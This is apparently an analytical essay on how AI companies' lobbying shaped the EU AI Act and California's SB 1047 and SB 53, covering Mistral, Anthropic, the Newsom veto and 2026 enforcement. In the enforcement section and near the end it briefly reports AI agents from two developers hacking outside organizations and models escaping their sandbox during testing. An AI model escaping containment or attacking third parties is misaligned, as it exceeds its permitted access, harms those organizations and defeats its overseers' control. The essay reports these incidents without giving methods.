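Corporate Europe Observatory claims that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales." The group campaigns against corporate influence in the EU and drew on research by two organizations with similar aims, Observatoire des Multinationales and LobbyControl. Its evidence of access is strong because it rests on meetings and Aleph Alpha's own lobbying papers. In those papers, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models, which was also the German government's position in November. But the meetings and the shared position do not show that the government would have taken a different position without the company.

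Both companies were open about what they wanted. An Aleph Alpha spokesperson told TIME that the company had advised officials on how large language models work and which technical capabilities they should consider. After the three governments' paper became public, Mensch said Mistral was "happy to see that the regulators are now realising" that the law should target applications. Both chief executives also accepted the final Act. Mensch told *Le Monde* that it was "perfectly manageable," and Andrulis credited "significant improvements on the finish line." They may have said this because they had got what they wanted, or just as plausibly because their models were below the threshold.

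American companies had been lobbying for much longer and with far more money. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all traveled to Europe to meet senior officials in 2023, and Google's Sundar Pichai met three commissioners in one day. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that 78 percent of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with corporate interests. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that, according to many people involved in the negotiations, the American companies lobbied less toward the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. They could have done this without coordinating with Mistral, since a company has little reason to pay for lobbying when someone else's will get the same result.

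It is therefore hard to call this an industry split. The start-ups presented themselves as rivals of the American giants and did compete with them commercially, but both groups wanted lighter duties for model developers. The businesses most likely to have an opposing interest were those that buy models and build products on them, because they would have borne more of the cost under the three governments' plan.

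The start-ups gave governments a national interest they could defend. A French minister would have found it much easier to persuade other Europeans to weaken the Act to protect a promising French company than to help Google. Bruno Le Maire, the finance minister, cited Mistral when he argued in November that "before regulating, we must innovate." IAPP reported that France and Germany also used their companies' prospects as an argument in the negotiations.

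The start-ups probably made the governments' revolt more forceful and easier to defend, but some resistance seems likely even without them. France's reversal is the best evidence that they mattered, because France held a very different position in 2022, before Mistral existed. But ChatGPT also appeared before France changed its position, and governments began to treat AI as an industry they did not want to miss. Macron announced €500 million for AI "champions" in June 2023, and Germany decided to nearly double its public funding for AI research. Large industrial companies also supported the open letter, and René Obermann, the chair of Airbus, helped organize it. Italy joined the revolt although it had no foundation-model company as prominent as the two start-ups.

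### Why binding duties survived

The three governments did not get what they asked for. The Act has binding duties for all general-purpose models, stricter ones for the most powerful, and fines for violations. The Parliament lost more than it gained compared with its June 2023 text, but it had already conceded the largest point in October, when it gave up equal treatment of all foundation models. The clearest loss from Spain's November 5 draft was the audit requirement. The last round of talks took place behind closed doors, so it is unclear who asked to remove it.

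The duties survived partly because the Parliament could refuse to approve the Act without them, and its members were fairly united. Voss, a German conservative, said the Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member from the green left, had called a similar idea "an absolute no go." A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on November 28 that dropping foundation models would be "a historic failure."

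The Council's voting rules also limited what France, Germany and Italy could do. A law needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The three countries have about 47 percent of the population, enough to deny the others 65 percent, but blocking a law takes at least four governments, so they needed another ally. Still, a Council presidency would be very reluctant to pass a law over the objections of the three largest member states, which gave them a great deal of bargaining power even without a veto.

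Negotiators also thought they had to finish by about February 2024, because the EU was due to elect a new Parliament that June. Failure would have embarrassed governments that had spent years promoting the Act as a world first.

Finally, the threshold made it easy for France and Germany to give way. They had defended their position by pointing to their own start-ups, and a threshold of 10^25 operations left those start-ups out of the top tier. Strict duties for the largest models then fell mostly on American companies, which Paris and Berlin had no obvious reason to protect. Their revolt had depended on national interest, so they had less reason to continue it once their own companies were spared.

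### The Microsoft deal

In February 2024, weeks before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that this undermined the case for a "sovereign" European industry, and Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Bertuzzi asked whether the companies were already preparing the deal during the negotiations.

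Microsoft's investment was small, equal to about 4 percent of the €385 million Mistral had raised two months earlier in a round led by the American firm Andreessen Horowitz. Britain's competition authority decided in May 2024 that the deal had not given Microsoft enough influence over Mistral to justify a merger investigation. A partnership announced in February also does not show what Mistral wanted the previous November, when it had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

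Still, the deal damaged the "European champion" argument. Governments had asked for lighter rules partly to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology, and Mistral was now relying on an American company for computing power and customers. European model developers may have had few alternatives to the American cloud companies, which suggests that Europe's main problem was a shortage of money and computing power. Exempting start-ups from safety duties would not have fixed that shortage. Aleph Alpha's shift in 2024 from building large models to helping businesses and governments use AI suggests the same problem.

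The argument nevertheless regained support. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called on leading developers to slow down, Mistral accused "some incumbents" of pushing for regulation that would favor them over competitors (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, made much the same accusation. Mensch then told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for rivals' "negligence" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). In October, he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). By then Mistral and the leading American developers disagreed publicly over safety,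 as they had not in 2023.

### Enforcement and requests for delay

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them, fine developers and order them to reduce risks. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer.

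The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their stricter duties. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organizations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. The Commission has since asked both companies for more details. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models that escape during testing, because it exempts research.

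The missing audit requirement has become more noticeable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter in which three nonprofits, two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Spain's 2023 draft would have given some of that work to auditors.

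In July 2025, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the Act. They wanted the pause to cover high-risk uses of AI and the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to start the next month. The Commission refused to delay the model duties, but in November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to postpone many of the rules for high-risk uses.

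The Parliament approved the Omnibus on June 16, 2026, and it took effect on July 27. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendments also simplify paperwork for smaller companies, ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, and give the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They leave the duties on general-purpose models essentially unchanged, as the law firm Heuking (2026) notes.

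The delay has satisfied few people. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry considers the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

Mistral got nearly the opposite of what it wanted in 2023, when it asked the EU to regulate applications and leave the underlying models alone. The EU is now enforcing its rules for models, while many of its rules for applications are still at least a year away.

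## Did divided companies decide the fate of SB 1047?

California's SB 1047 divided the leading AI developers, whereas in Brussels the American developers and the European start-ups had both wanted lighter duties for companies that build models. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic offered to support it in return for a long list of changes, and got many of them. The legislature passed the amended bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

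### What the bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, with the backing of three advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill between then and September. People who argued about it often had different versions in mind.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed an early version of SB 1047, from March. That version applied to "covered models," meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and any others likely to perform as well. The largest models at the time had probably used about a tenth of that. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out the model having a "hazardous capability." A model had such a capability if someone could use it to much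 more easily cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A model also met the definition if it could do that much damage by acting criminally on its own.

A developer that ruled this out, under penalty of perjury, avoided most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, essentially a safety framework. It also had to test the model after training and could not release it while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

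A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued binding guidance for developers, reviewed their yearly certifications and received reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Employees could report violations to the state attorney general, and their employers could not retaliate. The attorney general could ask a court to order a model shut down or deleted, and could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

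Other parts of the bill had less to do with catastrophes. They would have required developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices, and cloud providers to identify any customer that bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The state would also have planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

By June, the bill had been narrowed to models whose training took more than $100 million worth of computing power, along with some large modifications of them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). But the committee also proposed making the bill stricter by removing the exemption for models that a developer had judged safe and requiring outside audits from 2028. Developers would then need a certificate from an accredited auditor before they used or released a model. The March text had called for audits only "as appropriate,"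 so the mandatory audit came from the committee, five weeks before Anthropic first wrote to the legislature about the bill.

### What the companies asked for

The industry was divided over SB 1047 throughout. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed "a host of tech companies" among the bill's supporters, while the Chamber of Progress and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, before most of the largest developers had taken a public position. In June, Meta and Google sent Wiener letters criticizing it. Meta objected especially to making developers responsible for what other people do with their models, which was a serious problem for a company that gives its models away.

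In a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it did "not support SB 1047 in its current form" but promised to support it if legislators made all of its proposed changes. If they made only some, it "may or may not" support the amended bill.

Anthropic's main proposal was to replace most enforcement before harm occurred with deterrence. The existing bill let the state seek large penalties from a developer whose safety protocol fell short of the required standard, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. The company's own safety framework was less than a year old. Its leaders had spent months drafting it, but applying it to a product for the first time had still exposed many ambiguities.

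Under Anthropic's plan, every covered developer would publish a protocol but could decide what to put in it. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only against a developer that failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

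Suppose a developer's protocol included tests for help with biological weapons but none for help with cyberattacks. Under the existing bill, the state could have sued over the gap immediately. Under Anthropic's plan, the gap would have mattered only if somebody later used the model in a catastrophic attack. Anthropic's approach gives developers room to learn, but deterrence works poorly when the damage could exceed everything a company owns. A developer that would go bankrupt after a $1 billion disaster has no extra financial reason to prevent a $100 billion one.

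The plan suited Anthropic, which already had a framework and would have kept control of its contents. But it also accepted more liability, which is harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic predicted that a bill limited to what it called the "safety core" would attract broader support, because most of the opposition came from provisions that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

Ten days later, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), whose funds had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a much more hostile letter. It argued that the bill would affect start-ups despite the $100 million threshold, since several of its own companies had raised more than that to train models. But the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model, not the money a company had raised. The firm also compared the bill's computing threshold to export controls from the 1990s,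 whose limits on "supercomputers" would cover today's smartphones. That is a good argument against a limit based only on computing power, but SB 1047 also had the cost threshold, so a model of a given size would eventually have fallen outside the law as training became cheaper.

Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. A start-up that fine-tuned a covered model with enough computing power would have become a covered developer, whatever the fine-tuning cost. The firm also had a point about perjury, because executives would have had to certify how much harm a model might do, which is a matter of judgment. Their lawyers would probably have told them to list every imaginable risk.

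The firm's reading of the shutdown rule was less convincing. It claimed that developers would have to be able to shut down models outside their control. But the June text classed even an unmodified copy of a model as a "derivative," and it required developers to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled. The letter ended by asking for an approach that regulated bad outcomes rather than innovation.

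OpenAI waited until August 21 to oppose the bill, after Wiener had announced amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a letter that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should handle the national security risks of frontier models. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized a single provision, and that leaving California would not help because the bill applied to any developer doing business there. OpenAI's position was consistent with what Sam Altman had asked Congress for the year before, a federal licensing agency, but no such federal law was close to passing.

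Elon Musk was the last major figure to take a side. He wrote on August 26 that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. His company xAI was training very large models and might well have had to comply. Musk had called for AI regulation for many years. He was also suing OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

### What did the August amendments change?

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11 to 3 on August 15, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wiener announced the amendments the same day and presented them as a response to Anthropic and others in the industry. The amendments appeared in new versions of the bill over the following week.

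| Provision | What the firms wanted | What the amendments did | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | Anthropic: abolish it | Abolished it | Some of its powers, in another state agency, and a Board of Frontier Models |
| Penalties before any harm | Anthropic: only for missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols, or imminent catastrophe | Limited most penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat | Court orders before any harm |
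| Legal standard | Andreessen Horowitz: "reasonable assurance" is too vague. Anthropic: make the protocol's quality a factor in liability | Required "reasonable care" and made the protocol's quality a factor | A duty to guard against catastrophic harm |
| Perjury | Both: remove it | Replaced it with civil penalties | A duty to be truthful |
| Fine-tuned models | Anthropic: exempt those costing less than $10 million or 10 percent of the original, whichever is greater | Exempted those costing less than $10 million | Coverage of more expensive ones |
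| Outside audits | Andreessen Horowitz: too burdensome without agreed standards | Let a state agency set binding rules for auditors | A mandatory audit |
| Incident reports | Anthropic: allow 15 days | Nothing | A 72-hour deadline |
| Checks on cloud customers | Anthropic: delete them | Nothing | The checks |
| Whistleblowers | Anthropic: protect only direct employees, and only on matters related to the protocol | Nothing that satisfied Anthropic | Broad protection |
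| Shutdown | Andreessen Horowitz: too burdensome and open to abuse by hackers | Nothing | The ability to shut down models the developer controls |

The change to penalties probably weakened the bill most. Suppose a developer spent $200 million training a model, skipped the tests in its own protocol and released the model, and no harm followed. Under the July version of the bill, the state could have sought a penalty of up to $20 million. After the amendments, it could have asked a court to make the developer run the tests, but it would have needed to show an imminent threat to win a penalty. The amendments may have gone further here than Anthropic asked, since Anthropic's July proposal would still have allowed enforcement against a developer that did not follow its own protocol.

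The audit requirement survived in a milder form. In June, the committee wanted developers to get an auditor's certificate before release. By August, the bill required a compliance audit every year but did not require developers to adopt the auditor's recommendations. Anthropic had not asked legislators to remove audits, but it worried that the state could use its new power over auditors to reintroduce detailed rules about what a protocol should contain.

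It is hard to say how much Anthropic influenced these changes, because other critics wanted many of them too. Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the perjury provision, the fine-tuning rule and the division's powers. But Anthropic had offered specific replacements and possible support in return, which gave Wiener more reason to bargain with it than with a firm that seemed likely to oppose any version of the bill.

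### Did Anthropic support the final bill?

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Anthropic and Musk had "cautiously supported" SB 1047. In its August 21 letter to Newsom, however, Anthropic (2024) did not call its position on the amended bill "support" or ask him to sign it. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added, "we are not certain of this." It described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed.

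The letter was still useful to the bill's supporters. Anthropic told Newsom that compliance costs would probably be manageable for companies like itself, and that the thresholds largely exempted smaller ones. This was better evidence than a similar assurance from Wiener because Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill. Anthropic also saw value in requiring developers to be honest about their protocols, since nothing then prevented a company from misrepresenting its own.

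But a governor who wanted to veto the bill could find reasons in the letter too. Anthropic warned that the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that the rules for audits were ambiguous. It also blamed the bill's supporters for paying too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late. The letter is best read as a favorable assessment, but not an endorsement.

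### How the legislature voted

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Press reports from that week differ, with 41 to 9 in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) and 41 to 7 in Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024). Assembly members can add their votes later if doing so does not change the result, so the reporters probably used counts taken before all the members had voted. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day, by 29 to 9 according to Bloomberg Law and by a final count of 30 to 9 according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

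A bill needs 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly. Either SB 1047 had exactly that much support when the early result came in, and seven more members joined afterward, or many of its supporters were slow to vote. Another 13 members who had attended that day did not vote on the bill, which has the same effect as voting no. Seven Democrats voted against it, including Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley, and two Republicans voted for it.

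The bill would probably have passed even if Anthropic had joined the opponents. The Senate had passed a stricter version almost unanimously in May, before Anthropic had offered any support, and Assembly committees had approved the bill before the July letter. The August letter was addressed to the governor and arrived only a week before the vote. Still, Anthropic may have made some members more comfortable with the bill. It would have failed if eight of its 48 supporters had withheld their votes, and a change of that size is conceivable.

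### The campaign for a veto

Investors had organized against the bill for months. In June, Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, got more than 100 founders to sign a letter opposing it, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned publicly. Their opposition mattered politically because they could speak for small companies, whereas a complaint from Google would have looked more like self-protection. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also criticized the bill in an opinion article. Fortune (2024) noted that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors.

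On August 15, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives also asked Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to veto the bill if the legislature passed it. They included Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, whose districts cover parts of Silicon Valley. They argued that reliable methods for testing models did not yet exist and that the bill could discourage the release of open models. The next day, Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed." Newsom would therefore have prominent Democrats on his side if he vetoed it, though it is unclear how much companies in the members' districts influenced their position.

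Companies' official positions also hid disagreements among their staff. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a statement asking Newsom to approve the bill.

Both sides claimed public support, but their polls described the bill differently. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, found between 59 and 70 percent of Californians in favor in three polls that summer. The institute described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. The chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new agency to decide how companies could develop AI, and that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying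 "state bureaucrats."

Neither description was balanced. The institute's left out the costs, but the Chamber's was more misleading, because a small start-up could owe such a fine only if it had trained a model that cost far more than most start-ups could afford. For a first violation, even a $10 million penalty required a model that cost $100 million to train. The institute later worked with a critic of the bill on wording they could both accept, and the resulting poll found 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against. This poll, the best of these measures, suggests that the institute's earlier results were closer to the truth than the Chamber's. Still, most respondents had probably thought little about the bill before pollsters described it, so the governor had no strong reason to fear that a veto would lose him votes.

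### Why did Newsom veto it?

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. The last point contradicted OpenAI's argument that the matter belonged to the federal government. Newsom also noted that he had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous month.

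His first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and the law could give people "a false sense of security." The bill did exempt such models, and while a state agency could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million cost threshold. The coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce had made a similar complaint in April.

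This is a weak reason for a veto, though. A law that covers only some dangerous models can be a useful start, and the obvious way to fix it is to cover more. The investors who wanted a veto had complained that SB 1047 covered too many models. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models, so the threshold probably wasn't the real obstacle.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system instead of concentrating on high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had made much the same case in Europe. Regulating by use is sensible for software that screens job applicants or diagnoses patients, but it works less well for catastrophic misuse, because somebody who wants help with a biological weapon could ask an ordinary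 chatbot.

Newsom's phrase about basic functions also exaggerated what the bill required. Developers had to write one protocol for the model and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and similar disasters. They did not have to meet a separate standard for each use, such as summarizing an email. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi, a blogger who supported the bill, described the requirement as mostly having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That slightly understates the bill, which also included audits and checks on cloud customers, but it is closer to the text than Newsom's description.

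Newsom's remaining complaint was that the bill was not based on evidence about what AI systems could do and where they were heading. This was partly true, since Anthropic had called AI safety a young field without established methods. But the amendments had already let developers choose most of their own methods, and the required tests would have produced some of the missing evidence. Wiener called the suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

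Wiener also complained that the governor's office had not offered this input while legislators could still change the bill. By September, Newsom could only accept or reject the whole text, whereas governors in Illinois and New York have more flexibility. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received, and the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

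None of the stated objections seems sufficient on its own to explain the veto, and the economy may have mattered more. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Twelve days earlier, at a technology conference, he had said he worried about a "chilling effect," especially on open-source developers. Meta and the investors had been making a similar argument. After the veto, he asked Li and two other experts, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to help develop new guardrails. His choice of Li suggests that he trusted the bill's critics, but it does not show that any company persuaded him.

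### Did the concessions achieve anything?

Neither Anthropic's letter nor Musk's endorsement prevented the governor's veto of SB 1047. It is doubtful that the split among companies helped the bill through the legislature either, because the bill had won large majorities before Anthropic or Musk was on its side. If Anthropic made a difference, it was most likely in the Appropriations Committee, which could have held the bill back in August but instead approved it with the amendments. Without an offer from a major developer, the committee might have held the bill, or it might have demanded similar cuts anyway.

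A less flattering reading is that Wiener weakened the bill through the amendments without winning a decisive ally. Anthropic had predicted that a narrower bill would attract broader support, but it mostly did not among the large developers. OpenAI announced its opposition six days after the amendments, and Google and Meta did not change sides. Musk did not mention the amendments when he endorsed the bill. Anthropic moved only from conditional opposition to uncertain approval.

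This second reading fits the evidence better. Newsom vetoed the weaker bill and would almost certainly have vetoed the stronger one, so refusing to compromise would not have produced a stricter law in 2024. The split probably influenced which provisions reached his desk without determining whether any of them became law. However, if Google, Meta and OpenAI had joined Anthropic, he would have found it much harder to argue that the bill threatened innovation, so their opposition may have mattered more than Anthropic's partial support.

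The concessions had a longer-term drawback for people who wanted a dedicated regulator. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division to improve SB 1047's chances, and SB 53 did not include it either.

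## Why did California's second bill, SB 53, become law?

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another AI safety bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state. It does not require audits or a way to shut models down, and it sets no general duty to prevent catastrophes.

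The companies' positions had changed too. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all opposed SB 1047, did not register opposition. SB 53 was both milder and less opposed by industry, so simply comparing the two bills cannot show which difference mattered more, but the order of events is more informative.

### The governor's working group

The three experts Newsom had turned to after the veto led a working group on rules for frontier models. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on June 17, 2025, and called its approach "trust but verify." Developers know far more about their models than the government does, so the group wanted them to disclose their risk assessments and safety practices for outsiders to examine. The report cited the tobacco industry as a warning because it had concealed what it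 knew about smoking and lung cancer.

The Senate had already passed SB 53 in May by a vote of 37 to 0, but the bill then mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, so the vote is a poor measure of support for safety rules. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 9 press release from Wiener's office, announced new disclosure duties based on the group's recommendations.

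The final bill followed the group's advice on disclosure fairly closely. It also adopted the suggested mix of mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from the public. But the group had stressed independent evaluation, and the final bill requires none. SB 53 also includes a threshold based on a company's size, which the group had warned against because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model.

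### How the two bills compare

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All of them must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Developers only have to describe whether and how they deal with these risks. The bill sets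 no particular standard for a framework, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required, along with reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Required, but the developer decides what precautions it contains |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban, but large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment |
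| Outside checks | A yearly compliance audit | None, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No rule |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for managing safety risks |
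| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation for a first violation, mostly after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |

SB 53 is easier to enforce than SB 1047 in one respect. If a large developer skips the tests in its own framework, the state can seek a penalty immediately, without showing harm or an imminent threat. But a $1 million penalty is half a percent of the training cost for a developer that spent $200 million training the model.

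This is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, which was to let developers write their own protocols and have the state punish those that ignored or misrepresented them. Anthropic also asked for 15 days to report incidents and for whistleblower protections that covered only direct employees. SB 53 includes both provisions, which SB 1047 did not. The main proposal SB 53 leaves out is that courts should consider the quality of a developer's protocol after a catastrophe. The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic's influence produced these terms, since the working group also favored disclosure and many other companies wanted lighter rules.

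### The September cuts

On September 5, a week before the final votes, Wiener narrowed SB 53 considerably to address what the committee's analysis calls "opposition concerns." The amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They dropped whistleblower protections for contractors and the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. They also limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and stopped cities and counties from setting their own rules for frontier models.

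It is unclear who asked for each change. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, linked to a Politico story describing apparent input from OpenAI and others on the amendments. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

### Where the companies stood

Anthropic announced its support on September 8, three days after the amendments, and KQED described it as the first large AI company to back the bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said SB 1047's tests would have been "too rigid" and would soon have become outdated. Anthropic (2025) argued that without the bill, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. The company would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

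In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to align its rules with emerging global standards and avoid duplicating them, and noted that it planned to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, also argued for national rules over a patchwork of state ones. SB 53 partly accommodates this by letting the state designate federal rules as an alternative way to comply, if they are at least as strict.

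Meta was milder than in 2024. A Meta spokesperson said the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation and called SB 53 "a step in that direction," according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. The committee's list of supporters and opponents does not include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta or Andreessen Horowitz. But Andreessen Horowitz had published a blog post suggesting that some California bills might violate the US Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate commerce, according to All Global News' *Scott Wiener on AI Dangers & Big Tech Transparency*.

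Most of the formal opposition came from trade associations. The Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill outright, while TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators made further changes. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

In a joint letter, the last three groups welcomed the amendments but asked for further changes. They wanted companies to have 60 days to fix violations before facing a penalty, more flexible incident reporting, and clearer limits on responsibility for models that other companies had modified. They also complained that the revenue threshold exempted small developers of powerful models. These disagreements were much smaller than those over SB 1047, although the working group's report supported the complaint about the threshold.

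The Assembly approved the bill on September 12 with 59 votes in favor, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by a vote of 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### What did Anthropic's endorsement add?

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 probably made little difference in the legislature. SB 1047 had won 48 votes in the Assembly and passed the Senate by almost the same margin as SB 53, even though it was much stricter and Anthropic had not endorsed it. The main obstacle in 2024 was the governor, who vetoed SB 1047.

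Wiener's own account also points to Newsom. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener recalled working "very hard with the governor" on a bill "that he would sign." Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* reports that he expected audits might return under California's next governor, which suggests he saw Newsom as the main barrier to them. Wiener had an obvious reason to blame the governor for his concessions, but his account is consistent with the votes.

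If Anthropic had joined the trade associations in opposing the bill, Newsom could have said that no frontier developer supported it. But a veto seems unlikely even then, because the bill was based on his own working group's advice and its author had removed the most disputed parts. Anthropic's endorsement therefore seems to have made the bill politically easier to sign without deciding the outcome.

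The relative quiet of OpenAI, Google and Meta may have mattered more, because their opposition had helped Newsom argue in 2024 that regulation threatened innovation. But SB 53 gave them much less to oppose, and its milder text is probably the main reason they were quieter and Newsom signed it.

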